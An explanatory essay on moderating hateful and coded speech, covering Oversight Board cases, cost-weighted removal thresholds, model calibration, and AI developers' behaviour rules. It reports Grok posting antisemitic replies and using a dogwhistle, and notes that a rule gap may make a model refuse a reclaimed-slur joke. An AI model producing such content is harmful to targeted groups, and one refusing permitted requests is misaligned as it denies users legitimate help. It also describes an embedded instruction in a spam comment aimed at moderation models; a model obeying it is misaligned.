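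White supremacists use the "OK" gesture as a code for "white power" because the fingers can form a "W" and a "P". Meta replied that the emoji mostly means "okay", including in South Africa. That is true of the emoji in general, but "read between the lines" is an instruction to look for a hidden meaning, and the pictures suggest what it is.

A majority of the Board agreed that the caption, emojis and photographs together indicated a racist message. They still voted to leave the post up because they read the hate rule's ban on support for segregation as covering only advocacy, and they didn't think nostalgia for apartheid amounted to a call to restore it. A minority thought the post clearly expressed support for segregation, and that coded speech can be "alarmingly non-ambiguous". They would have removed the soldier post too, since they considered a positive display of the flag to be support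 for what it represented.

The members divided differently under Meta's separate rule on dangerous organisations, which also covers hateful ideologies. Under that rule, Meta removes material by default if the user's intent is ambiguous. All the members found that both posts broke the rule, the majority because the posts made "unclear references" to white separatism and the minority because they glorified it. But the posts stayed up because the majority also applied a test from human rights law, under which a restriction must be necessary and proportionate. They thought violence or discrimination was unlikely to follow soon, and suggested milder measures such as no longer recommending the posts to users.

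The majority therefore understood the code in the photo grid, and better detection would have added little to what they already believed. The Board judged what the post conveyed separately from what a platform should do about it. A model that labels such a post "hateful" or "not hateful" combines the two judgements.

The minority also cited the comments under the posts, many in Afrikaans, as evidence that audiences had understood the message. Comments can show how people understood a post, but they don't prove what its author intended, and they appear only after people have seen the post.

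### A presumption for or against a phrase

"From the river to the sea" refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which contains Israel and the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Some people hear it as a call to destroy Israel and drive out or kill its Jewish population. Others use it to call for equal rights or self-determination for Palestinians. In *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024), the Oversight Board considered three Facebook posts from November 2023, shortly after Hamas's attack on Israel and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza.

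The first was a comment containing the phrase as a hashtag, a second hashtag, "#DefundIsrael", and hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. The second was an image of watermelon slices spelling out the phrase, along with "Palestine will be free". The third was a Canadian organisation's statement, which condemned "Zionist Israeli occupiers" and declared solidarity with Palestinian Muslims, Christians and anti-Zionist Jews. Meta left all three up, and the Board agreed. It found signs of solidarity with Palestinians in the posts, but no call for violence or exclusion and no mention of Hamas.

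A dissenting minority wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas unless a post clearly signals otherwise, because the phrase appears in Hamas's 2017 charter and because of the October 2023 attack. The majority replied that too many people use it in other senses, and also rejected a milder proposal to treat the phrase as a trigger for review.

A presumption would matter most for a post that contained only the phrase. The majority would leave it up, and the minority would presumably remove it. The majority's approach better suits a phrase with so many users and meanings, but it will protect some people who do mean it violently. Even if the Board had known exactly how often people use the phrase in each sense, its members could still have disagreed about whether wrongly removing a post is worse than wrongly leaving one up.

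### Reclaiming slurs and throwing them at others

In 2021 an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted ten pictures, each showing a word used to insult effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, made the purpose very clear. It said that the user didn't "condone or encourage" the words, had been called one of them, and wanted to "reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post. The first took no action, the second removed it, the third restored it after an appeal, the fourth removed it again, and the fifth upheld that removal. Meta eventually restored the post because an employee happened to notice it and asked for another review. The Oversight Board called the removal a clear error. It said that a statement of intent isn't always necessary or sufficient for an exception, but should alert a moderator that one may apply.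 It found this statement convincing in combination with the rest of the post.

Meta couldn't explain the errors because its moderators don't record their reasons. The moderators may have reacted to a listed word and stopped reading, or had trouble with guidance that Meta supplied only in English. Any removal also took down all ten pictures, because Meta couldn't remove a single picture from an Instagram set.

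The Oversight Board reached a different result in *South Africa slurs* (September 2021). A user whose profile picture showed a Black person argued in a post that poverty among Black South Africans had worsened since 1994. The user told readers that if "you think" living and studying among white people makes you "deputy-white", you need your head examined. The user ended by calling "you" several names, including the n-word and the k-word, South Africa's most charged racial slur. Facebook (now Meta) removed the post, and the Board upheld the removal.

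Both users wrote about injustice and said they meant well. But the Instagram user was discussing words that other people use as insults, while the South African user applied slurs to readers. The choice of slur also mattered. Facebook said that Black people had reclaimed the n-word but never the k-word, and the Board noted that the South African user could have made the same argument without the k-word.

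The decision is weakest on self-reference. The majority held that "you" and "your" distanced the user from the targets, who were relatively privileged Black people. A few members thought the exception for self-referential use should apply because the user was criticising part of the targeted group. "You" seems like poor evidence of being an outsider, since people often scold members of their own group in the second person. A Black user might also belong to the group the slur targets but not to the privileged minority the post criticises, and the rule doesn't specify which group counts.

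The user's profile picture didn't resolve the ambiguity. The Board accepted that a speaker's race can sometimes matter, but noted that a profile photo doesn't prove who is posting. It also agreed that collecting data on users' perceived race would raise serious privacy concerns. So even with experts and plenty of time, the Board relied mostly on what the user had written.

### What selected appeals can show

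The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more posts that Meta wrongly removed. In one, a Greek drag queen described their own walk using a slur for gay men. In another, a Turkish speaker in Berlin used a similar slur about themselves while joking about shocking other Turks. In a third, an Ecuadorian greeted a friend with a slur for Indigenous and mestizo people that is often used affectionately in Ecuador. The last two were a rap battle and a history of an Indian revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur. Meta restored all five after the Board brought them to its attention.

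All five decisions involve errors by Meta because the Board issues this kind of short decision only after Meta has admitted a mistake. The proportion would be the same even if Meta were wrong about only one post in a million, so it can't be used to estimate Meta's error rate.

The fuller decisions have a similar problem, because a user has to appeal and the Board then picks a few cases that raise important or difficult questions. The decisions therefore leave out people who give up after a removal and hostile posts that nobody reports. The Arabic post shows another source of bias. The Board pointed out that Meta's staff are less likely to notice a mistake if the post isn't in English or comes from a group with few members at the company.

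But a single case can show that a particular mistake is possible and how it got past each check. The "tugeges" case shows that human review doesn't help when the reviewer uses the same faulty list as the software. The Arabic case shows that fluent speakers can disagree about a post that includes an explicit explanation. The dissents show that people can still disagree after seeing all the available evidence, which is a reason not to count every disagreement with the Board as a model's error.

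To estimate ordinary error rates, someone would have to recheck a random sample of Meta's decisions, including decisions to leave posts up. Meta audits its accuracy internally, and in 2024 the Board asked it to publish the results in a form that could be compared across languages. By June 2026, Meta had launched the first version of a new measurement system but hadn't shared any data from it.

### From automatic removal to language models

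Until 7 January 2025, Meta's software looked for hateful posts and removed them automatically. Meta told the Oversight Board that removals now depend on reports from users and from organisations it calls Trusted Partners. It made exceptions for countries in crisis and other high risks, so software could still remove the Kenyan comment a month later. Meta also rewrote its hate rules, but the Oversight Board noted in a case about a drag performance that the f-word stayed on the slur list and the exceptions for positive uses remained.

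The Board criticised Meta for making the change hastily and without publishing any assessment of its effect on human rights. It was also concerned that people in many parts of the world rarely use Meta's reporting tools. The number of reports had little to do with the Board's conclusions in its cases, which is another reason for doubt. The rates here are calculated from the approximate figures in the decisions.

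| Post | Views | Users who reported it | Reporting users per million views | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian monkey clip | 22,000 | 12 | about 550 | Remove |
| Soldier with old flag | 600,000 | 3 | 5 | Leave up |
| Apartheid-era photo grid | 2 million | 184 | about 90 | Leave up |
| "River to the sea" comment | 3,000 | 4 | about 1,300 | Leave up |
| Watermelon image | 8 million | 937 | about 120 | Leave up |
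| Arabic slurs | 9,000 | 3 | about 330 | Leave up |

The only post in the table that the Board wanted removed had far fewer reports than the watermelon image, and a lower rate of reports than the "river to the sea" comment. Six posts are too few to establish a pattern, and their audiences were very different. People also report posts for unrelated reasons. Two of the three people who reported the Arabic post said it contained nudity or sexual solicitation. Reports can bring a post to Meta's attention, but they can't determine what it means.

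Meta increasingly wants language models to do that. After the January 2025 change, it began using them more widely to give a second opinion, mainly on posts that other systems had already flagged for removal. This can catch posts flagged by mistake, but it can't do much about violating posts that were never flagged. No language model reviewed the two monkey emoji posts.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years to find serious violations such as scams and illegal content. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models and that Meta would rely less on moderators from outside companies. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that the company had begun to deploy them by the first half of the year.

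The plan goes beyond scams. In *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026), Meta says that advanced AI can adapt better to "code words, emoji meanings, and slang". For now, Meta will use it alongside the older classifiers and human reviewers, and will also train the classifiers on samples of its decisions. This could make the classifiers better at interpreting emojis, but it could also pass on mistakes. If the advanced AI wrongly removed affectionate uses of a slur, the classifiers could learn to do the same, and agreement between the two systems would then be poor evidence that either was right.

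The Oversight Board opened an inquiry into moderation with language models on 1 October 2026. The Board says in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and will write guidance for the whole industry. It hopes that language models will reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in languages with little training data, but warns that they struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Its questions for the public include how models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how outsiders could audit the system.

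The Board also hopes language models will give better explanations. Meta's moderators left no record of why they removed the Arabic post, whereas a language model could write down a reason for every decision. But the models in Chance and Chang's audit often repeated the wording of their instructions without labelling posts any more accurately, so an auditor would need to check the decisions as well as read the reasons.

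## Calculating when to act under uncertainty

The Oversight Board's members agreed that the apartheid photo grid carried a racist message but disagreed about whether to remove it. What to do about a text depends on both how likely it is to be hostile and how bad each possible mistake would be. Decision theory has a simple rule for combining the two.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a model estimates that a text is hostile with probability p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the model acts, the text is innocent with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the model does nothing, the expected cost is pM. Acting is better when

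$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The fraction on the right is the threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version and points out that the costs needn't be money, since only their ratio matters. Following the rule can mean acting on a suspicion that is probably wrong. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because paying out on a fraud would cost far more than annoying a customer.

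Each action has its own threshold because some false alarms are worse than others. If wrongly removing a post is four times as bad as missing an offensive one, the model should remove a post only when the probability that it is offensive is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If asking a needless clarifying question is only a quarter as bad as a miss, the model should ask when that probability is above 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20%.

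The earlier calculation with invented numbers gave a 17% chance that an author was using a phrase in code, or 67% if a second cue was present. At 17%, a model that weighs mistakes this way should do nothing, though the probability is close to the point where it should ask. At 67%, it should ask but not remove the post. A platform that can't ask has other mild options, such as the warning screens, labels and limits on sharing listed in *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021).

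Changing how bad each error is considered to be can reverse the verdict on the same text. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) mainly counts a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for removal at one sixth, or 16.7%. The text at 17% would then be just above that threshold.

These thresholds come from comparing each action with doing nothing, and they hold only if the action prevents all the harm. Asking the author what they meant usually doesn't, because a hostile post may stay visible until they reply. If a miss counts as 1 unit of harm and asking prevents only half of it, asking about a hostile post still leaves 0.5 units.

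| Expected cost | 17% likely to be hostile | 67% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Ask | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Remove | 3.32 | 1.32 | 0.40 |

Asking is better than doing nothing only above 33%, and removal is better than asking only above 88%. The threshold for removal has risen from 80% because asking is a milder option that achieves part of what removal does.

### When hostile posts are rare

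Suppose that 2% of 100,000 posts are hostile, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It correctly flags 1,800 posts and wrongly flags 4,900, so only 27% of the posts it flags are hostile. Under the original weights for each kind of error, that is high enough to justify asking a clarifying question but far too low to justify removing the post.

The real base rate can be much lower. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. The same detector would perform far worse at that rate.

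| Out of 100,000 posts | 2% hostile | 0.29% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts caught | 1,800 | 261 |
| Hostile posts missed | 200 | 29 |
| False alarms | 4,900 | about 4,990 |
| Share of flagged posts that are hostile | 27% | 5% |

At the 2% base rate, 80% of the detector's flags would be right only if it raised at most 450 false alarms. It would have to flag fewer than one in 200 innocent posts, instead of one in 20.

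Tonneau and colleagues found no cut-off score that would let a platform remove most hate speech without also removing a lot of harmless speech. Even among the top 0.5% of tweets by score, 38% were merely offensive, meaning rude or aggressive without attacking a protected group. Models also flagged tweets that only mentioned hate speech. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier study of the same day's tweets, gives the example of someone asking whether it was "the political scientist" who had called Ukrainians subhuman.

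Tests with equal numbers of hostile and harmless texts hide this problem. They are still useful for measuring the two kinds of error separately, as Hu (2026) did in *Safety-Flag*. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu then combines the two error rates with the base rate π and the number of times λ by which a miss is worse than a false alarm:

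$$\text{cost per post} = (1-\pi) \times \text{false alarm rate} + \pi\lambda \times \text{miss rate}$$

If 2% of posts are harmful, OLMo would misjudge about 10.7% of all posts, while flagging nothing would misjudge only 2%. Flagging nothing is therefore better if misses and false alarms are equally bad. A miss would have to be more than ten times as bad as a false alarm before OLMo became worth using for automatic decisions. Some of Hu's harmless texts come from a test designed to provoke false alarms, so OLMo would probably do better on ordinary posts. Still, any platform should make this comparison before it switches on a filter.

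A model's probability also depends on the base rate of hostile texts in the data it was tuned on. Elkan shows how to correct the probability when the base rate changes but the hostile and harmless texts are otherwise of the same kind as before. The correction multiplies the odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. If a model tuned on equal numbers of hostile and harmless texts gives a post a 90% probability of being hostile, the odds are 9 to 1. On a site where 2% of posts are hostile, the corrected odds are 9 × 2/98, which is a probability of about 16%.

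### Disagreement about the costs

People who consider false alarms the worse error often point to speakers who were wrongly silenced. Techdirt describes LGBTQ users who lost posts for reclaiming slurs or answering abuse, and people Facebook locked out after they shared hateful messages they had received. Douek cites Facebook removing anti-racist skinheads while trying to remove white supremacists. Another worry is that those in power may label their critics' speech harmful. Douek also quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely's summary of American free speech law, that "false-positives are not to be tolerated". Taken literally, that would put the threshold for removal at 100%.

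People who worry more about missing offensive speech point to the harm it does to its targets. Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking online hate to worse mental health and to violence. Targets may also stop taking part in discussions, which silences them too. A missed dogwhistle can do further harm because other people may repeat it without knowing its coded meaning, as the reporters did with the Horton advertisement.

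Chiao and Harel (2023) argue in *Content Moderation Online* that even if wrongly blocking someone is worse than letting one insult through, trolling can become so common that it outweighs the resentment of the few people a filter blocks by mistake. This is a good reason to have a filter on a site where moderators can't keep up, but it isn't by itself a reason to lower the threshold, because the formula already minimizes total harm however many posts there are. Volume changes the threshold only if insults get worse as they accumulate, for example because a person can shrug off one but leaves the site after fifty. That seems likely, and it would make M larger on a site full of abuse.

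One could ask users what the errors cost. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, had 160 social media users rate decisions by an imaginary platform. On the researchers' preferred scale, a missed hateful post scored −28.1 and a false alarm −16.7, which would put the threshold at 37%. (The paper's discussion states the reverse, that users minded false alarms more, but its own table contradicts this.)

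That calculation leaves out the credit participants gave for correct decisions, which was 36.3 for leaving a harmless post alone and 18.2 for catching a hateful one. Elkan's general formula compares each mistake with the correct decision it replaces. A false alarm is then a loss of 53.0 (from 36.3 down to −16.7) and a miss is a loss of 46.2, so the threshold rises to 53%. The same answers support either threshold, depending on whether leaving a harmless post alone counts as a benefit or just as what users should expect anyway.

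### Who pays for each error

Lammerts and colleagues surveyed users in general, but the errors affect some people more than others. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports that older classifiers wrongly flagged every harmless post mentioning "bisexual" in its data, but only 3% of those mentioning "Buddhist". It also found high rates of both false positives and false negatives for groups that people stereotype as cold and incompetent. Members of these groups are harmed both when a filter removes their posts and when it misses attacks on them.

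Adding up harm can hide who bears it. Suppose a stricter filter would catch 100 more coded insults against Jews and wrongly remove 20 more posts by gay users. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, the change is worth making by this measure, because it avoids 100 units of harm and causes 80. But the gay users bear those 80 units and get nothing in return. Douek notes that American free speech law rejects the idea that some speakers should put up with being silenced for a greater good.

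Keeping the old filter also imposes a loss on one group for another's benefit, in this case 100 insults. Someone will lose either way, but the platform can still consider how the losses are spread rather than only add them up. It could report both error rates for each group and refuse any change that pushed one group's rate above a fixed limit, even if the total loss fell.

The problem is less severe when both kinds of error harm the same people. Gay men are the targets when a filter misses a hostile use of the f-slur, and often the speakers when it removes a reclaimed one. A platform could reasonably ask them how to weigh the two errors. They may well disagree, as the annotators in the study of reclaimed slurs did, but at least the people choosing the ratio would be the ones it affects.

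### Probabilities that mean what they say

An 80% threshold is useful only if about 80% of the texts that a model rates as 80% likely to be hostile actually are. A model whose probabilities match outcomes in this way is calibrated, but many models aren't. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments that human raters had already judged. On average, only 49% of raters agreed when the model rated a comment 97% likely to be toxic.

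All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident too. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number, which developers choose by comparing the model's past probabilities with the right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B the number was 9, which turns a reported 99% into about 62%. Across the six models, the correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about a sixth to a third of its original size.

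Hu observes that temperature scaling doesn't change any verdicts. That is true when the cut-off is 50%, because a text above 50% stays above it. With a cut-off of 80%, however, a text that scaling lowers from 99% to 62% stays up when it would otherwise have been removed.

Newer models seem better calibrated, though the evidence is thin. Yadav also tested 14 recent large models on 56 comments, and the average gap between their probabilities and human judgements ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Hu found guard models better calibrated on average than general ones, but in Yadav's comparison Llama Guard 3 had the worst calibration, with a gap of 43 points. Because calibration varies with the material, a platform has to check it on its own posts.

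A model's calibration has to be checked separately for each group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that a model is unfair if the same confidence corresponds to different accuracy for different groups. For example, if posts rated 80% likely to be toxic are toxic 80% of the time in most cases but only 50% of the time when they mention gay people, a single threshold will wrongly remove far more posts that mention gay people.

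Yadav raises a harder problem, which is that the number may not be a probability. If raters split evenly on whether a comment is toxic because their values differ, there is no hidden fact about its toxicity, so the split doesn't mean the comment has a 50% chance of being toxic. The formula still gives an answer, but it does so by weighing some raters' views against others'.

### Referring posts to a human

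A model can also abstain, which in moderation usually means passing the post to a person. Yadav assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 5 to a miss and 0.5 to a human review, and assumes that the reviewer's decision is final. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, these penalties imply leaving a post up when the probability that it is offensive is below 10%, sending it to a reviewer between 10% and 50%, and removing it above 50%. Without reviewers, the platform would remove posts above 16.7%, so review spares posts between 16.7% and 50% from automatic removal.

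Abstention helps if a model is less confident when it is wrong. Hu measured the error rate on the decisions each model kept after passing the least confident half to a human. For Gemma 2 9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% on all the texts to 8.4% on the half it kept. For Qwen2.5 32B, it fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo's error rate on the half it kept was still 24.7%, because it was confident about many of its mistakes. Temperature scaling can't fix that, since it leaves the texts in the same order of confidence.

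Another signal is whether a model's decision changes when the wording changes. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares a model's actions on a clean English text and a mixed-language version of the same content, and sends the post to a reviewer if the actions differ.

Platforms also have to decide what human review is for. Yadav found that the model's own confidence was a fairly good guide to which comments to refer if the aim is to avoid serious mistakes, but useless if the aim is to let people decide the cases on which people disagree. The model gave a 96% probability that a sarcastic comment about "the sub-species 'women'" was toxic, but only 40% of raters agreed. The model could easily be too confident about reclaimed slurs and coded phrases as well, so those comments would not be referred.

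Yadav got a better signal of disagreement by asking the model several narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, and measuring its uncertainty on each. But this worked no better than chance on a second dataset, about hate speech.

Researchers also differ on which posts reviewers should see first. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) found that sending reviewers the comments with the least certain toxicity scores worked better than sending those with the highest scores. Tonneau and colleagues instead recommend starting with the posts that score highest for hate and engagement. The first approach suits systems where the model decides every post the reviewers don't see, because their time is best spent on its likely mistakes. Where only people can remove posts, reviewers should start with those most likely to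 need removing.

The models in the Twitter study were good enough for the second arrangement, because about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, but the company had too few moderators. In a simulation with the number it reported, review prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

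### Speakers who adapt

Any fixed rule gives hostile speakers something to work around. Douek reports that after the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, people altered the killer's video to evade detection and uploaded at least 800 visually distinct versions to Facebook. A rule about wording is easier to evade, because changing a phrase takes much less work than editing a video.

A model's estimates go out of date when speakers adapt. In the example with invented numbers, the second cue was useful only because it was more common in coded posts. If people who use the code learn this and start using the cue only as often as everyone else, the probability that a post containing it is coded falls from 67% to 17%. A platform that keeps using the old figure will mostly punish people who never knew the code.

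This objection applies more to fixed lists and outdated numbers than to the formula. A platform can keep the same weight on each kind of error and re-estimate the probabilities from recent posts. Keeping the exact cues secret would slow adaptation, but it would also make it harder for honest users to learn what they did wrong. Graded responses also help, because a speaker who stays just under the threshold for removal can still get a label or a question.

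Innocent speakers adapt too. Chiao and Harel argue that blocking speech in advance can freeze a norm that people would otherwise have revised, because nobody sees the violations or argues about them. For example, the reclaimed slur "queer" became much less offensive because people kept using it without contempt. A filter that removed all those uses would have left mostly hostile ones, and anyone who checked it against the remaining posts would have concluded that it was right to treat the word as offensive.

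### Whether offence has a price

Some people will object that the harm of an insult and the harm of being silenced are too different to compare. Douek discusses Justice Antonin Scalia's version of this objection, that such balancing is like asking if a line "is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Douek replies that decision-makers can't avoid weighing these interests, and that rules which seem to avoid it only hide the judgement.

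The formula makes that reply more precise. A platform that removes posts at 80% and leaves them up at 79% is behaving as if a wrongful removal were four times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. But this doesn't show that the ratio is right, or that the platform is entitled to choose it. Douek concedes that platforms have neither the competence nor the legitimacy that such decisions seem to need. The formula also doesn't refute the view that certain speech deserves protection whatever the consequences, but someone who holds that view can exclude such speech from the calculation and use the formula for the rest.

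Many decisions require only a rough estimate of how bad each mistake is. Suppose people can agree only that a wrongful removal is between three and ten times as bad as a miss. The threshold for removal is then between 75% and 91%, so the text at 67% should stay up anywhere in that range. If a needless question is between a tenth and a half as bad as a miss, the threshold for asking is between 9% and 33%. At 67% the model should ask, assuming the question would clarify the speaker's intent. At 17%, whether it should ask depends on how bad a needless question is within that range.

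## What AI developers instruct their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave and use them in training. Both companies rely on instructions, reasons and, in OpenAI's case, many worked examples to guide how the models handle offensive and ambiguous messages. Neither sets a numerical threshold for hostility.

### OpenAI's rules on intent and hate

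The OpenAI rules described here come from the October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but the announcements in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on hate or users' intentions.

Users and developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can override many of the rules, but not those at the "root" level of authority. These include the rules on assuming good intentions and on avoiding hateful content.

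If a request can reasonably be read as either acceptable or unacceptable, the model should assume the acceptable reading and not judge the user. For example, if someone types only "legal insider trading", the model should explain how company insiders can lawfully trade shares. It should also write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking the user to justify the business. Evidence of bad intent can override this assumption.

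OpenAI's rule on hateful content limits what the model writes even when the user means well. The model must not produce slurs, insults or other demeaning language aimed at protected groups. It may reproduce hateful material for critical, analytical or educational purposes if it doesn't endorse it. In one example, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes one antisemitic sentence, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. The rejected answer quotes the same sentence but adds only that it was a common slogan. OpenAI therefore expects the model to mark hateful material as a quotation and to frame it critically.

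The rule leaves some common cases unclear. It makes no exception for reclaimed slurs, so a gay user who asks for a joke about himself that uses the f-slur may get a refusal, even though Meta's platform rules would allow him to post it. It also doesn't mention fiction. The novelist who wants a French soldier to say "boche" could point to another rule, under which the model should help with creative work without imposing an objective point of view, but that rule has less authority. It is also unclear whether the ban covers "boche" at all, because OpenAI's list of protected characteristics includes race and religion but not nationality, and ends with "etc."

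### Questions the model shouldn't ask

OpenAI generally tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question. But in its rule on illicit behaviour, it tells them never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, the model should calculate it without asking whether they plan to build one.

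OpenAI doesn't say whether the ban on such questions also applies to hateful content. It would make sense there, because hostile users can lie and honest users would be put under suspicion. A question can still be useful if the answer would change the reply. For instance, a model translating an insult could ask whether the user wants an equally harsh word or an explanation of the original. The earlier suggestion that a model should ask when it is unsure about a speaker should therefore be limited to questions about what the user needs, not whether they are a bigot.

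### Anthropic's range of senders

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and act. It relies more on judgement than the Model Spec does and has no separate rules for slurs. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to avoid assuming bad intent on thin evidence or moralising when nobody asked.

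Claude usually can't check who is writing, so Askell and colleagues suggest that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to the whole group. Suppose 1,000 people ask what "cosmopolitan" means in a suspicious post, and 50 of them want to use the word as antisemitic code themselves. Explaining it helps the other 950 and gives the 50 little they couldn't find elsewhere. If 1,000 people instead ask for new antisemitic codes that moderators won't recognise, even 50 hostile users could do a lot of damage with them, while most researchers could work with existing codes.

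Claude can use this method without believing that a particular user is innocent. Askell and colleagues say that some tasks are fine even if most requesters mean harm, because the possible harm is small, while others are too dangerous even if only one requester in a million would misuse them. This applies the reasoning of the threshold calculation to a group of senders.

The drawback is that an honest person may get a worse answer because of what other people might do with it. Context can reduce this problem, because people who ask for antisemitic codes after an hour of discussing a thesis on antisemitism are a different group from people who open with that request. Clear ill intent also matters. Claude should explain how to reset a bank password, but not to someone who says they want to steal their grandmother's money.

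Google's rules are less specific. In 2025, its policy guidelines for the Gemini app said Gemini shouldn't dehumanise people or advocate discrimination based on legally protected characteristics. They didn't specify how Gemini should handle slurs in translations or questions about slurs.

### Four requests

The table applies the two documents to four kinds of message. Neither document gives an example of a translated slur or a dogwhistle, so parts of the table are inferences, marked "probably".

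| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter containing a slur | Translate what the user supplied and add nothing hateful | Silent on slurs; probably translate |
| Explain a dogwhistle | Silent on dogwhistles; probably explain the code and give critical context | Silent on dogwhistles; probably explain without suspecting the user |
| Write a bigoted joke | Refuse and offer something that demeans nobody; silent on reclaimed humour | A matter of judgement; probably decline openly |
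| Do an ordinary task despite a hostile aside | Do the task but leave discrimination out of the result; silent on whether to mention the aside | Silent on asides; probably do the task without a lecture |

The translation rule is part of a broader exception that lets OpenAI's models translate, summarise or classify restricted or sensitive text supplied by the user. The reasoning is that someone who already has a text gains little from a new version of it. This works well for a great-grandfather's letter, but is weaker if a user wants an insult translated into German to send to a German neighbour who couldn't have understood the original. The exception covers both cases, though other rules could apply if the user states a plan to harass someone.

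OpenAI's Model Spec treats jokes differently depending on their target. A model should roast a balding computer science professor who asks for it, but it shouldn't give a pupil new ways to taunt a gay classmate. The approved reply to the pupil declines to write taunts about anyone's identity but doesn't call the pupil a bully, and it offers ideas for getting laughs without putting people down.

Hostile asides are harder to handle because the user hasn't asked for anything hateful. In OpenAI's closest example, a user asks for a flatmate advertisement that says "no white people". OpenAI says the model should write the advertisement, leave out the exclusion and briefly explain why. But if a user writes, "Fix this formula, the boche in accounts broke it again," the corrected formula wouldn't contain the slur, so the model would have nothing to leave out.

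In another example, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and the model should sympathise without joining in the mockery. OpenAI also discourages unrequested personal comments about users, which suggests the model should just fix the formula. But it allows polite pushback and warns against agreeing with users to please them. The model clearly shouldn't repeat the slur, but it's unclear from the text whether it should object to it.

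### When the deployer writes the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, leaves more of these choices to the organisation using it. It is a pair of models that anyone can download and run. The organisation supplies a written policy along with the text to be judged, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict and an explanation. The organisation can change the policy without retraining the model.

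Whoever writes the policy therefore has to settle the questions that the Model Spec leaves open. Suppose a forum bans slurs but allows members of a group to reclaim them, and someone posts "We boches stick together". The policy writer could instruct the model to trust "we" unless something else in the post is hostile, to treat the poster as an outsider unless there is better evidence of membership, or to return "unclear" and pass the post to a person. These instructions give different results for the same post, and choosing between them means weighing false alarms against misses.

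Whoever writes a policy also becomes responsible for its factual mistakes, such as when Meta listed "tugeges" as a slur. A clear policy doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In Chance and Chang's audit, adding definitions to the prompt made some models more lenient without making them much better at telling reclaimed uses from attacks. Deployers should therefore test each new version of a policy on posts they have already labelled, including hostile ones.

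OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy, and that this reasoning takes time and computing power. A small forum may not have that many examples, so it has more to gain from using a written policy than a large platform does.

The text being judged can also contain instructions. In one Model Spec example, a comment advertising a cryptocurrency contains a message to language models saying it isn't spam. The model should ignore this instruction and label the comment as spam. Similarly, a moderation model could treat "Note to moderators: this is a reclaimed use" as weak evidence about the author, but shouldn't obey the note.

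### Grok's posts in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a series of antisemitic replies on the social network X when instructions about tone overrode its other rules. Some replies were about an account named "Cindy Steinberg" that appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in Texas floods. Grok drew attention to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use to suggest that Jews are always to blame. It also praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

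"Every damn time" contains no slur, and most people use it to complain about everyday annoyances. Its hostile meaning came from the surname beside it. Grok used a dogwhistle correctly, which goes further than failing to notice one. As with the replays of the Horton advertisement, the effect on readers didn't depend on intent.

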